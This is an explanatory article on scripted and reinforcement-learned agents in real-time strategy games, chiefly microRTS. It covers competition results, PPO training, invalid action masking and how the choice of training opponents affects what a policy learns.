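# Scripted and reinforcement-learned agents in real-time strategy games: why hand-written tactics can win

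## Real-time strategy games, scripted agents and learned policies

Real-time strategy (RTS) games are war games in which players gather resources, build units and fight without taking turns. StarCraft is the best-known example. Artificial intelligence researchers have worked on the genre for more than twenty years because a player has to run an economy over thousands of time steps while controlling many units, with very little time for each decision.

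Scripted agents play these games by following rules written by a person, and they neither learn nor look ahead. Search-based agents choose actions by simulating possible continuations of the game. A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps game states to actions and gets its parameters from training. Learned policies have won the famous victories. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players at StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five reached a superhuman level at Dota 2, a team game with many of the same difficulties. But scripted agents won most of the early annual competitions in microRTS, a small RTS game for research. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón et al., 2021) reports that policies trained against one strong opponent frequently lost to WorkerRush, a script whose rules fit on three lines.

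### The game

Santiago Ontañón developed microRTS (often written μRTS) as a simplified RTS game that keeps the genre's main mechanisms. Two players compete on a rectangular grid, commonly 8×8 or 16×16 cells, and each unit or building fills one cell. Some cells hold resources and disappear once workers have emptied them. A base stores resources and trains workers. Only workers can gather resources and build bases and barracks. They can also fight, though *microPhantom* (2020), a paper about a competition bot, rates them weak against every other unit. A barracks trains light, heavy and ranged military units. A player wins by destroying everything the opponent owns. Under the microRTS AI competition's *General Rules* (2025), a game on a 16×16 map is a tie if neither player has won after 5,000 cycles.

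Among the military units, light units generally beat ranged units, ranged units beat heavy units, and heavy units beat light units. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes light units as the fastest and the least resource-intensive, good for early pressure and for catching ranged units. Ranged units have few health points but outpace heavy units and can shoot them from a distance. Heavy units move slowly and take a lot of time and resources to train, but light units do them little damage. No army is therefore best against all others, and a player who knows what the opponent is training has an advantage.

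At each step in microRTS, a player may give every idle unit one order: wait, move one cell, harvest, return resources, produce something, or attack a target in range. Orders take time to finish (an attack takes five steps), and both players' orders run simultaneously. A move combines the orders for all of a player's units, so the number of possible moves can be very large. *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of moves available in a typical position at about 35 for chess and 180 for Go, and cites reports of more than 10^22 for microRTS on a 16×16 map. The competition gives players 100 milliseconds to choose each move.

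In microRTS, by default, both players see the whole map and nothing happens by chance. StarCraft is harder in that a fog of war hides whatever lies outside the sight of a player's own units, the maps are far larger, and a game may involve hundreds of mobile units. But its interface makes control easier. The standard research interface to StarCraft II imitates human controls, so an agent can select a group of workers and send them to a mineral field, and the game engine then finds the path, brings the load to the closest base and sends the workers back for more. Huang and colleagues gave their microRTS agents no such help, so an agent had to order each one-cell move of a worker separately.

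### Two short scripts

A rush is an early attack with cheap units, meant to win before the opponent benefits from investing in its economy. microRTS comes with several scripted rushes, two of which appear throughout the research. *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning* (2025) used both as baselines, and the rules below follow its descriptions.

```
WorkerRush, at every step
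  base:           train a worker whenever the stock allows it
  one worker:     harvest, bring the load to the base, repeat
  other workers:  go to the closest enemy unit and attack it

LightRush, at every step
  base:           train a worker if there is none
  worker:         harvest; when the stock covers a barracks, build one
  barracks:       train a light unit whenever the stock allows it
  light units:    go to the nearest enemy unit and attack it
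```

Suppose WorkerRush and LightRush play on a 16×16 map, WorkerRush starting in the top left corner and LightRush in the bottom right, each with one base and one worker. WorkerRush sends its worker to the nearest resource cell and starts training a second. The second worker sets off across the map as soon as it appears, a walk of twenty-odd single-cell moves, and a third follows once the harvester has gathered enough resources to train it. LightRush already has a worker, so its base stays idle. It spends all its resources on a barracks, and nobody harvests while its only worker is building. The outcome then depends on whether the first attackers arrive before the barracks has produced a light unit. If they do, they face one worker and some defenceless buildings, but if they arrive a little later, they run one at a time into stronger units.

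The scripts' results depend largely on how far units must walk. *Game Tree Search Based on Non-Deterministic Action Scripts in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Barriga, Stanescu and Buro, 2017) reports round-robin tournaments among fifteen agents. WorkerRush won 76.5% of its games on an 8×8 map, 55.5% on 16×16 and 30.5% on 24×24, while LightRush's win rate rose from 24.0% to 46.1% to 66.2% on the same maps. These figures are averages over all opponents, not results for the pairing just described, but they are consistent with the effect of walking distance.

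Neither script responds to what the opponent is doing, beyond finding the closest target. LightRush does not delay its barracks when enemy workers approach, and WorkerRush never recalls units to defend the base. The scripts are strong because they carry out one sound plan from the first step, without delay or wasted orders.

### Stronger scripts and search

CoacAI, which won the microRTS competition in 2020, and Mayari, which won in 2021, are also scripted agents, and later researchers have used them as the standard strong opponents. Both are Java programs with hand-written rules for resources, production and combat, whereas the rush scripts follow a single fixed plan. Leenders and colleagues give a fuller account of TMA, the 2024 winner. TMA contains four scripts: a rush and a defence with workers, and a rush and a defence with military units. At every step, a controller selects one of them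 by making two yes-or-no decisions. It prefers military units once it has a barracks, when resources pile up or when the enemy is far from its base. It then sets the number of harvesters, the reserve above which the base trains more workers, and the production priorities. These priorities take account of the enemy's most numerous unit type and favour ranged units when no path to the enemy exists. TMA performs no search and adapts to the opponent only in ways its author thought of beforehand.

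A search-based agent simulates alternatives before acting. NaïveMCTS, a common baseline, samples combinations of unit orders, simulates each some way forward and scores the resulting position. (MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more of its simulations on branches that have scored well.) With 10^22 combinations, it can sample only a tiny fraction in 100 milliseconds, so many designers use scripts to narrow the choice. The simplest version of Puppet Search, a method by Barriga and colleagues, considers only which of four rush scripts to follow next, and simulates the consequences for both players. Barriga and colleagues noticed that it often opened with WorkerRush, then switched to stronger units and set the leftover workers to gathering. None of the four scripts contains that plan, since each uses a single harvester.

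Search depends on the simulator. microRTS includes an exact one, but the makers of commercial games seldom release theirs. In *An Analysis of Model-Based Heuristic Search Techniques for StarCraft Combat Scenarios*, Churchill, Lin and Synnaeve tested a search method that simulates the fight and then assigns each unit one of several small scripts. They played it against a script that attacks the closest enemy, across 1,000 battles per scenario, and counted a draw as half a win. With 15 marines against 16, the method scored 1.0 in the simulator and 0.22 in StarCraft itself. With 15 flying units against 17, it scored 1.0 in the simulator and 0.94 in the game. The simulator ignores collisions between units, and flying units do not collide, which probably explains much of the difference. A scripted agent does not need to simulate the fight, and neither does a learned policy once trained.

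### How a policy learns

Reinforcement learning starts with a policy that acts more or less at random and adjusts it according to the rewards it collects. At each step the policy receives an observation of the game. Huang and colleagues describe each map cell with 27 binary numbers, divided into five groups for hit points, resources, owner, unit type and current action. For a cell containing an idle worker with one hit point, exactly one number in each group is 1. A 16×16 map becomes 6,912 zeros and ones. The neural network uses these to compute a probability for each possible action, and the program draws an action at random according to those probabilities. The game then advances and returns a reward $r_t$.

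The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Huang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Policy gradient methods then change the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right]$$

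where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In words: play many games, and make each action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. The expectation runs over the games actually played in training. As far as the mathematics goes, the opponent is simply part of the environment that turns one state into the next, so an opponent that never appears in training has no influence on the gradient at all.

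This estimate is noisy. An action may precede a high return by luck, or because the position was already won, and one large update on a bad batch of games can wreck a policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind most of the microRTS agents in this literature, deals with both problems. It replaces the return by an advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$, which is how much better things went than a second output of the network, the value function, had predicted for that state. It also limits how far a single batch of games can move the policy. The central part of the objective, as Goodfriend (2024), in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*, sets it out, is

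$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the games. Huang and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.1$. With this setting, if an action had probability 0.20 and its advantage is positive, the objective rises with the action's probability up to 0.22. Above that, clipping keeps the objective flat, so a further increase brings no gain. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.18. The full loss also penalises errors in the value function and includes a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, so that the policy keeps exploring. Huang and colleagues ran 24 games in parallel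 and trained for 300 million steps.

What the policy learns depends on which events are rewarded. A sparse reward is given only for the result of the game. A shaped reward also counts intermediate events, such as harvesting a resource or producing a combat unit, so an untrained agent can start learning long before its first win. The size of these intermediate rewards matters a good deal. The agent can train against scripts or by self-play, against current or earlier versions of itself. Self-play doesn't establish how badly the agent would do against an opponent built to beat it (its exploitability).

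Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy another player's recorded actions, so it needs neither a reward nor an opponent. DeepMind began training AlphaStar this way, on replays of human players from the top quarter of the ranking. According to Goodfriend, the resulting networks already rated among the top 16% of human players before any reinforcement learning.

### Fifty million ways to order one unit

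A chess program can list its legal moves and score each of them. In microRTS even the orders for one unit are too many for a network to have an output for each. Huang and colleagues encode an order in eight parts: the cell of the unit that is to act, the type of action, a direction each for moving, harvesting, returning and producing, the type of unit to produce, and the position of the target to attack. A naive network would treat every combination as a separate action, which the authors put at about 50 million on a 16×16 map. The ranges they list come to rather more:

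$$256 \times 6 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 6 \times 49 \approx 116 \text{ million}$$

Nearly all of these combinations are redundant. The game engine uses only the parts that apply to the chosen type of action, so an order to move south appears 18,816 times in this scheme, once for every setting of the parts the engine ignores. A network that learned about one of these duplicates would learn nothing directly about the others.

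Action composition addresses this by having the network output a separate set of probabilities for each part of an order. The probability of the whole order is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the policy gradient also splits into a sum over the parts, and the training algorithm needs no other change. The number of outputs is now the sum of the sizes of the parts rather than their product. Huang and colleagues give the total as 301 instead of 50 million, though their listed ranges add up to 333. Either total is smaller by a factor of more than 100,000.

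A player may own a dozen units, so a policy that controls one unit has to be extended to control them all. Huang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, the program calls the policy for one unit after another and updates a simulated copy of the game between calls, so that each choice takes account of the orders already given. In the second, called GridNet, the network gives an order for every cell of the map in a single pass, and the game discards the orders for cells that don't contain one of the player's units. On a 4×5 map where the player has two workers and a base, GridNet issues 20 orders and the game uses only three. The best agents of the two types had similar win rates against a pool of bots, 91% and 89%. The software's maintainers later settled on GridNet because it is simpler and works more easily with self-play and imitation learning.

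Most of the remaining orders are illegal at any given moment. A barracks cannot move, a worker cannot harvest from an empty cell, and a unit cannot step onto an occupied one. Invalid action masking removes such orders before the program draws an action. The network gives each option a score, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Before that step, the mask replaces the score of each illegal option with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. Suppose a worker may move in four directions, the untrained network gives each a probability of 0.25, and the third is blocked. After masking, the probabilities are 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. The gradient for the blocked direction also becomes zero, so the network does not have to learn to avoid it.

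Masking rules out actions that achieve nothing, such as walking into a wall, so a policy doesn't have to learn from experience to avoid them. Huang and colleagues trained agents with and without it. In Goodfriend's summary, the agent with masking won 82% of its games and the agent without it won 0%, against a pool of 13 bots that included one that plays at random. Each percentage comes from the best of four training runs, which may somewhat overstate the masked agent's result but can't explain the other agent's 0%. The gain came from masking directions and targets as well as action types; masking action types alone had little effect. Full-game results were also worse when the researchers masked the choice of actions but computed the gradient as though no mask existed, although this shortcut had worked just as well on simple tasks.

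Goodfriend later found that the invalid action mask allowed some invalid moves. microRTS does not let a unit enter a cell that another unit is already moving into, but the original mask blocked only cells with a unit standing in them. He added the missing case to the mask for his own agent. Leenders and colleagues still train with PPO and invalid action masking in 2026.

A scripted agent avoids these difficulties because its programmer has dealt with them in advance. When WorkerRush tells a worker to attack the closest enemy, other code measures the distances, finds a path around obstacles and issues a legal move at each step. microRTS has one interface that provides this kind of help and a low-level one that doesn't, and Huang and colleagues deliberately gave their agents only the low-level one. Their policy had to learn from reward alone that a worker should walk to a resource cell, harvest,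 walk back and deliver the load, and that repeating this is worthwhile. By their count, human knowledge still entered their best agent in three places, through the reward function, the masks and the hand-written bots it trained against.

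## Who has won when scripted and learned agents met

Scripted agents have won most open contests in RTS games. Learned policies won two of the contests in the table below and have also beaten strong scripts in researchers' tests outside competitions.

| Year | Contest | Winner | Kind of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | microRTS | POLightRush | scripted |
| 2018 | microRTS | Tiamat | search-based |
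| 2018, 2019 | microRTS with fog of war | POAdaptive | hand-written, with a constraint solver |
| 2018 | StarCraft: Brood War, AIIDE | SAIDA | scripted |
| 2020 | microRTS | CoacAI | scripted |
| 2020 | StarCraft: Brood War, AIIDE | Stardust | scripted |
| 2020 | Halite (Kaggle) | a rule-based entry | scripted |
| 2021 | microRTS | Mayari | scripted |
| 2021 | Lux AI Season 1 (Kaggle) | Pressman, Kirwin and Sturrock | learned |
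| 2022 | Kore (Kaggle) | a rule-based entry | scripted |
| 2023 | Lux AI Season 2 (Kaggle) | a rule-based entry | scripted |
| 2023 | microRTS | RAISocketAI | learned |
| 2024 | microRTS | TMA | scripted |
| 2025 | Planet Wars, GECCO and CoG | TeamTitans | not given in the standings |

### microRTS before 2023

The MicroRTS AI competition was set up, according to its organisers, because building a StarCraft bot takes so much engineering that research questions tend to come second. Every agent plays every other agent on a set of maps, earning one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

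Goodfriend names POLightRush, a version of LightRush that can also handle fog of war, as the winner in 2017. Tiamat, a search-based agent, won in 2018. Two scripts won later, CoacAI in 2020 and Mayari in 2021.

For some years the competition also had a track in which players could not see the whole map. POAdaptive, later renamed microPhantom, won this track in 2018 and 2019. It uses constraint programming, in which a programmer states the conditions a good decision must meet and a solver finds a decision that meets them. The paper *microPhantom* reports only seven participants in 2018 and six in 2019, including four baseline bots each year that were supplied for comparison. POLightRush, one of those baselines, was POAdaptive's hardest opponent in both years.

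No learned agent won the competition in this period, but Huang and colleagues showed in 2021 that one could play at the level of its winners. They trained on a single 16×16 map for less than three GPU-days. Goodfriend reports that Huang and colleagues' best agent nearly always beat CoacAI. The best GridNet agents usually lost to CoacAI, although their win rate against the whole pool of bots was only two points lower than the best agent's. An average over many opponents can therefore hide regular losses to one of them.

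### RAISocketAI in 2023

RAISocketAI, Scott Goodfriend's entry, was the first agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to win the competition. It has seven neural networks and uses one in each game, depending on the map and the computer's speed. Of the eleven agents entered that year, nine were ordinary programs, one was a program written by a search algorithm, and only RAISocketAI used neural networks.

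The organisers added six baselines, which took part in the tournament but could not win it. They included Mayari, as the previous winner, and the fog-of-war versions of the two rush scripts. NaiveMCTS uses plain tree search. RandomBiasedAI acts at random, though *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning* notes that it is five times as likely to attack, harvest or return resources as to do anything else. 2L is a set of programs produced by an automatic method that the organisers had developed. Each pair of agents played 20 games on each map, ten from each side, and the results on eight maps announced in advance decided the winner.

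| Agent | Role in the contest | Win rate over all opponents | RAISocketAI's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayari | baseline | 82% | 65% |
| 2L | baseline | 76% | 60% |
| RAISocketAI | winner | 72% | |
| ObiBotKenobi | second place | 66% | 51% |
| POLightRush | baseline | 55% | 68% |
| POWorkerRush | baseline | 53% | 79% |

RAISocketAI's 72% was the best result among the eleven submissions. The two agents that scored higher were baselines, and RAISocketAI beat both of them in direct games. The overall figure is an average over sixteen opponents, so an agent can lose to its closest rival and still finish ahead by beating the others more reliably.

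RAISocketAI won about 65% of its games on average against the other five agents in the table. Mayari averaged about 66% against its other five, if any draws as player 2 count as wins. Mayari's ten-point lead in the overall figures must therefore come mostly from games against the other eleven agents. For example, against the script POLightRush, Mayari won 88% of its games as player 1 and lost none as player 2, while RAISocketAI won 64% as player 1 and lost 29% as player 2.

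Slow hardware probably caused some of RAISocketAI's defeats, since the agent skipped its turn whenever its network took too long. In Goodfriend's benchmark, which had no such constraint, the agent won 87% of its games against Mayari and 83% against CoacAI. The tournament figures are still the better measure of how the whole system performed under the competition's conditions, because late decisions also lose games.

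The two rush scripts still won more than half their games in 2023, after six years of competition. The field included RandomBiasedAI, which raised everyone's average a little, but most of the scripts' opponents were programs that people had written for the contest. ObiBotKenobi, the best of these, is much more elaborate than a rush. According to Leenders and colleagues, it scores each unit's possible actions by rules that depend on the unit's role, then checks that the chosen actions do not conflict. It came within about a point of an even result against RAISocketAI.

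### Programs written by a search algorithm

2L falls between the two categories. It follows explicit rules, like a script, but an algorithm found those rules by searching for good programs in a small language that people had designed for RTS strategies.

*Choosing Well Your Opponents* (2023) uses hill climbing to search for programs. The search changes part of a program and tests the new version in games against selected opponents. If the change helps, the search continues from the new version. Each round produces a program that can serve as an opponent in later rounds, and 2L is a procedure for choosing which of these earlier programs the next one should have to beat.

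In simulated competitions on seven maps, 2L won 76% of its games against CoacAI and 66% against Mayari. Mayari beat LightRush in every game, WorkerRush in 74% and CoacAI in 91%. The researchers also tried three older ways of choosing the opponents. Programs from fictitious play and double oracle won more games against Mayari than they lost, and those from iterated best response were about even with it. 2L did less well in the official 2023 tournament, where it split its games with Mayari almost equally. Some of the maps were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but the tournament is the more independent test.

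*Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (2024) introduced another synthesis method, LISS, which searches among programs that differ in behaviour rather than just in text. The researchers ran their own tournament with LISS and the three latest competition winners at the time, CoacAI, Mayari and RAISocketAI. On six of the maps, RAISocketAI won every game against CoacAI and Mayari. Against LISS, it won 59%, 12% and 2.5% of games on three of those maps and none on the other three.

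LISS's developers reported these results, and they had RAISocketAI available as an opponent, whereas RAISocketAI finished training before LISS existed. Even so, it is striking that RAISocketAI always beat two strong scripts but almost always lost to LISS on the same maps.

### TMA and the ranking of 2026

In 2024, the competition's top submission was again a scripted agent, TMA. It placed highest among the submissions both on the maps announced in advance and when the organisers added the hidden maps. Leenders and colleagues report that only two baselines, Mayari and CoacAI, finished above TMA, and only in one of these rankings.

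In 2025 the organisers kept the competition's classic track and dropped the other two, which had drawn little interest. They also added an informal track, which uses the same game but allows agents that need more time or a more complicated technical setup. This suits neural networks, which have to compete with scripts that decide almost instantly.

Leenders and colleagues compared agents from several years directly in 2026, on three 16×16 maps. They let every agent play every other from both sides, usually ten games for each arrangement, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This model gives each agent $i$ a strength $s_i$ and sets the chance that it beats agent $j$ to

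$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j + h)}}$$

where $h$ is a small correction for the starting side. Only differences between strengths matter. A lead of one point corresponds to winning 73% of games.

| Agent | Kind | Strength | Games won (draws count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | learned | 3.10 | 91% |
| TMA | scripted | 2.59 | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues' GridNet agent | learned | 2.30 | 83% |
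| ObiBotKenobi | scripted | 1.85 | 79% |
| Mayari | scripted | 1.16 | 68% |
| CoacAI | scripted | 0.69 | 56% |
| Droplet | search-based | 0.36 | 56% |
| Aggrobot | scripted | 0.16 | 56% |
| WorkerRush | scripted | −0.09 | 55% |
| LightRush | scripted | −1.18 | 36% |
| RandomBiasedAI | random | −6.40 | 1% |

RAISocketAI's strength is 0.51 higher than TMA's, so it would be expected to win about 62% of games if the starting side is ignored. The uncertainty ranges of the two strengths overlap, and TMA was ahead on one of the three maps, so RAISocketAI is only the probable leader at this map size. The GridNet agent's strength needs more caution because it comes from only one map, the one on which Huang and colleagues had trained it. On the other two maps, where the bases stand in different places, it lost every game, including those against RandomBiasedAI.

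The same study includes two new learned agents trained with PPO. One is a conventional policy, and the other has an extra component that gives it strategic commands such as "train light units". On one of their training maps, both won at least 95% of decisive games against TMA, Mayari and CoacAI, and at least 97% against WorkerRush and LightRush. They had met all five scripts in training. RAISocketAI, a learned agent they had never met, beat both and was a harder opponent on this map than even the best scripts. The conventional policy won one game in a hundred against it, and the commanded one won about a third.

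### StarCraft: Brood War

The StarCraft tournaments are older than the microRTS competition and use Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. AIIDE, a yearly conference on artificial intelligence in games, runs one of the best known. Two bots play the full game under fog of war. Under AIIDE's *Tournament Rules*, bots should stay within 42 milliseconds per frame. Games stop after 86,400 frames, an hour of play at normal speed, and the in-game score then decides the result. When Ontañón and colleagues reported on the first microRTS competition in 2018, human players were still much stronger than StarCraft bots.

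In 2018 SAIDA, a scripted agent from Samsung, won the AIIDE tournament, and Facebook's CherryPi came second. CherryPi's developers wrote its build orders (plans for what to construct and train, and in what sequence) by hand, while a neural network learned when to switch between them. Jonas Gehring and colleagues published research on this kind of switching the same year. In their method, as Leenders and colleagues summarise it, the network receives only what the bot has scouted and is also trained to predict how many units the opponent is hiding.

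SAIDA and CherryPi both relied largely on hand-written rules to control their units, so their match is weak evidence on whether a network can do this better than a script. The learned part of CherryPi made a few large decisions per game, choosing among plans that already worked.

Stardust, the AIIDE winner in 2020, and BananaBrain, another later tournament winner, are also scripted agents. Scripted StarCraft bots often learn in a simpler way, by recording earlier games against each opponent and choosing the opening that has done best so far. This needs no neural network and only a handful of games, but it can't produce an opening that the programmer didn't supply. The AIIDE tournament was still taking new entries in 2025.

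### Kaggle and Planet Wars

Kaggle, a platform for programming competitions, hosted four turn-based contests resembling RTS games between 2020 and 2023, by Goodfriend's count. Rule-based agents won Halite, Kore and the second season of Lux AI. Isaiah Pressman, Liam Kirwin and Robert Sturrock won the first season of Lux AI in 2021 with an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning. Their network issued orders for every cell of the map, as GridNet does in microRTS. The best learned agent in the second season, by F. Limburg, came fourth, and Goodfriend later used its network design for RAISocketAI.

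A learned agent won one season of the contest series, and a rule-based agent won the next. Both the game and the competitors changed between seasons, so the two results can't show whether the scripts or the learned agents had improved more.

In Planet Wars, players own planets that produce ships, and they send the ships to capture more planets. TeamTitans, a team from the Frankfurt University of Applied Sciences, won both contests in 2025. The first took place at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation. In the planet-wars-rts standings, TeamTitans won 99.0% of its 1,200 games with full information. The next agent, which combines greedy choices with some look-ahead, won 62.7%. Results were closer in a smaller league with hidden information, where TeamTitans won 74.7% and a greedy agent won 53.3%.

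At the second contest, held at the IEEE Conference on Games (CoG), the organisers randomly varied the number of planets, their growth rates and the speed of the ships between sets of games, so an agent could not prepare for just one configuration. planet-wars-rts' *IEEE CoG 2025 Results* lists TeamTitans first again, followed by NanaBoshi and GalacticArmada. The standings don't classify agents by method, so TeamTitans' wins can't count as evidence for either scripts or learning.

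One GECCO entry was evidently a learned policy, since its file name indicates a graph neural network (a type of network suited to objects and the links between them) trained with PPO. It finished last of eleven, winning 0.3% of its games, while an agent called Careful Random won 12.2%. A policy that does worse than random play probably malfunctioned or had very little useful training, so this result is weak evidence about what learning can achieve in the game.

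### Learned agents on small budgets

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five needed training on a scale that few competitors could afford, but some individual developers have succeeded with much less.

Clemens Winter used a single GPU to train an agent for CodeCraft, an RTS game in which players normally write programs to control a fleet of drones. In work published in 2021, the agent beat scripts that Winter had written himself. The comparison is useful because he knew the game well enough to write both kinds of player, but it depends on how good his scripts were, whereas an open tournament gives many programmers a chance to write a better one.

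Winter later turned to microRTS, where others had already written a strong script, CoacAI, which had won a past competition. Goodfriend reports that Winter's method can train an agent in 20 minutes, on one consumer-grade GPU, to beat CoacAI on a 10×10 map. The network treats units as a list of objects, whereas most microRTS agents process the map as a grid. The small map makes the task easier, but the result shows that an agent can learn to beat a former competition winner without months of computing. RAISocketAI's training took 70 GPU-days and covered ten maps.

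A learned agent also did well in a recent contest in Generals.io, a grid-based strategy game with hidden information. Arnold (2026), in *Generals bot competition*, reports that his reinforcement-learned agent came third of 116 in the contest's one-week phase.

### Language models against the old bots

The MicroRTS LLM Competition at the 2026 IEEE World Congress on Computational Intelligence tested whether large language models, a newer kind of learned system, could play real-time strategy games. Entries faced RandomBiasedAI, three rush scripts, Tiamat and CoacAI in a single-elimination format on an 8×8 map and a 16×16 map. The final score was the average of the two map scores, each from 0 to 100.

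Contestants in the MicroRTS LLM Competition submit a Java program and name the language model it uses. The template in *How to Submit Your Agent* uses Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as its example. The Java program connects the model to the game, and entrants decide how much of the play to leave to the model and how much to write by hand, so a high score could reflect either the model or the hand-written code. The reference bots also represent an early standard of play. CoacAI, the most recent winner among them, dates from 2020 and ranks well behind both TMA and RAISocketAI in the ranking by Leenders and colleagues.

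Language models can also help write a player before the game begins, and the player then runs as an ordinary program during the match. Leenders and colleagues mention InnateCoder, a 2025 method that uses programs generated by language models to guide the search for a complete strategy, and describe its programs as competitive with past microRTS winners.

### What the results have in common

Scripts have won more of these contests than learned agents, but few competitors have entered learned agents. RAISocketAI was the only neural network among eleven submissions in 2023, and it won. Goodfriend thinks the cost of training and the difficulty of debugging have kept others from entering one. The win count therefore doesn't show how often a well-trained policy would beat a good script.

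The direct comparisons are more favourable to learning. In microRTS, the best learned agents have beaten the best hand-written ones on small and medium maps, both in an official tournament and in their developers' tests. On the same maps, though, a learned agent's results can vary widely between opponents, and an opponent's general strength is a poor predictor of whether the agent will lose to it. The conventional PPO agent of Leenders and colleagues won all 100 of its games against TMA, the second-strongest agent in their ranking, but won 54 and lost 45 against ObiBotKenobi, which ranked fourth and had not been part of its training.

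Scripts have odd weaknesses too. On one 16×16 map, CoacAI lost all ten games to WorkerRush as the first player and won all ten as the second. These failures are easier to reproduce because many scripts make the same moves every time, and a programmer can read the rule that caused them.

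## Training against a fixed set of opponents

The simplest way to find opponents for a policy is to take existing agents and play them again and again. The choice of agents, and how often each one appears, then determines which defeats training can correct. Suppose that opponent $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the training games and that the policy wins a fraction $w_i$ of them. Its overall win rate in training is

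$$J = \sum_i p_i w_i, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

If the reward depends only on winning, training tends to increase $J$. Each opponent's share also multiplies its term in the gradient, so an opponent with a small share has little influence on each update.

In the mixed pool that Huang and colleagues used, CoacAI was the opponent in 18 of the 24 parallel games, while RandomBiasedAI, WorkerRush and LightRush had two each. This gives

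$$J = \tfrac{3}{4}\, w_{\text{CoacAI}} + \tfrac{1}{12}\, w_{\text{Random}} + \tfrac{1}{12}\, w_{\text{WorkerRush}} + \tfrac{1}{12}\, w_{\text{LightRush}}$$

A policy that loses every game to WorkerRush and wins all the others scores 11/12, or about 92%. Each percentage point gained against CoacAI raises the score as much as nine points gained against WorkerRush, so gaining just over 11 points against CoacAI makes up for losing every game to WorkerRush. The following table compares two invented policies.

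| | Win rate against CoacAI | Against WorkerRush | Against each of the other two | $J$ | Plain average over the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95% | 0% | 100% | 88% | 74% |
| Policy B | 80% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 95% |

Policy A has the higher $J$, although most people would rather enter policy B in a tournament. A policy need not lose to an opponent with a small share, because a way of playing that beats everyone in the pool also has the highest possible $J$. The shares matter when beating different opponents requires different play, or when training ends before the policy has learned to deal with the rarer ones.

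An opponent outside the pool has $p_i = 0$, so the policy can lose every game to it without changing $J$, and the weakness does not appear in the training results. A designer could replace the average with the lowest $w_i$ in the pool, so that good match-ups cannot offset a bad one. This would rule out policy A, but it still would not account for opponents outside the pool.

The shares in this example are shares of playing time. Each of the 24 slots contributes the same number of steps to an update, and a new game starts as soon as one ends, so an opponent whose games are short makes up a larger share of games than of playing time.

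### One training opponent or four

Huang and colleagues first trained their agents against CoacAI alone. They then tested them in 100 games against each of 13 bots, and the agents often lost to scripts as simple as WorkerRush. Leenders and colleagues ranked CoacAI above WorkerRush, so the agents were losing to a weaker opponent that they had not trained against. A plausible reason is that a policy trained only against CoacAI has had no chance to learn when the first WorkerRush attackers arrive or how many defenders it takes to stop them.

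Switching to the mixed pool improved the GridNet agents considerably but only mildly improved the agents that order one unit at a time. Huang and colleagues give no reason for the difference. They picked the best of the four runs by its win–loss record in training, so the weighting of opponents in the training pool also influenced which agent they tested.

Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with some of the test bots. When the pool changed, three of the 13 test bots (the two rushes and RandomBiasedAI) became training opponents, so an agent could raise its average without playing any better against the other ten.

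The best agent's overall win rate of 91% does imply success against unfamiliar opponents, though. The test pool contained seven search-based bots, none of which had appeared in training. Even if the agent won every game against the other six bots, it must have won about 83% of its games against these seven:

$$\frac{13 \times 0.91 - 6}{7} \approx 0.83$$

Training against four scripts was thus enough to prepare a policy for most of the search-based bots of the time, at least on the map where it had trained. In the test, the agent also always started in the top left corner, as it had in training. Huang and colleagues suggest rotating the map when it has to start from the opposite corner.

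Training against the same pool can produce a weaker agent. Zwingenberger (2022), in *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments*, trained a different kind of network against the same four scripts for 100 million steps, a third as many as Huang and colleagues used, and tested it against the same 13 bots. It won 91% of its games on an 8×8 map and 76% on a 16×16 map. On the larger map it never dominated even its four training opponents, so unfamiliar bots cannot account for the whole shortfall. Zwingenberger attributes the shortfall to the reward.

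### How Droplet beat the trained agent

Huang and colleagues' best agent struggled most against Droplet, one of the seven search-based bots. Droplet usually opens with a worker rush, like the script the agent had trained against, but it chooses its moves by search. Yang and Ontañón (2019), in *Guiding Monte Carlo Tree Search by Scripts in Real-Time Strategy Games*, investigated ways of using scripts to guide a tree search while keeping its guarantee of convergence, and Droplet follows this approach. According to Leenders and colleagues, it steers the search towards the moves that scripts suggest and looks ahead before deciding. It can therefore depart from the plain rush when it finds a better move in simulation.

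The agent's defeats usually went as follows:

1. The agent builds its first barracks.
2. Droplet destroys it, which other bots rarely managed to do.
3. The agent tries to build another barracks, and goes on trying until it has used up its resources.
4. Droplet has more resources left, trains more workers and wins.

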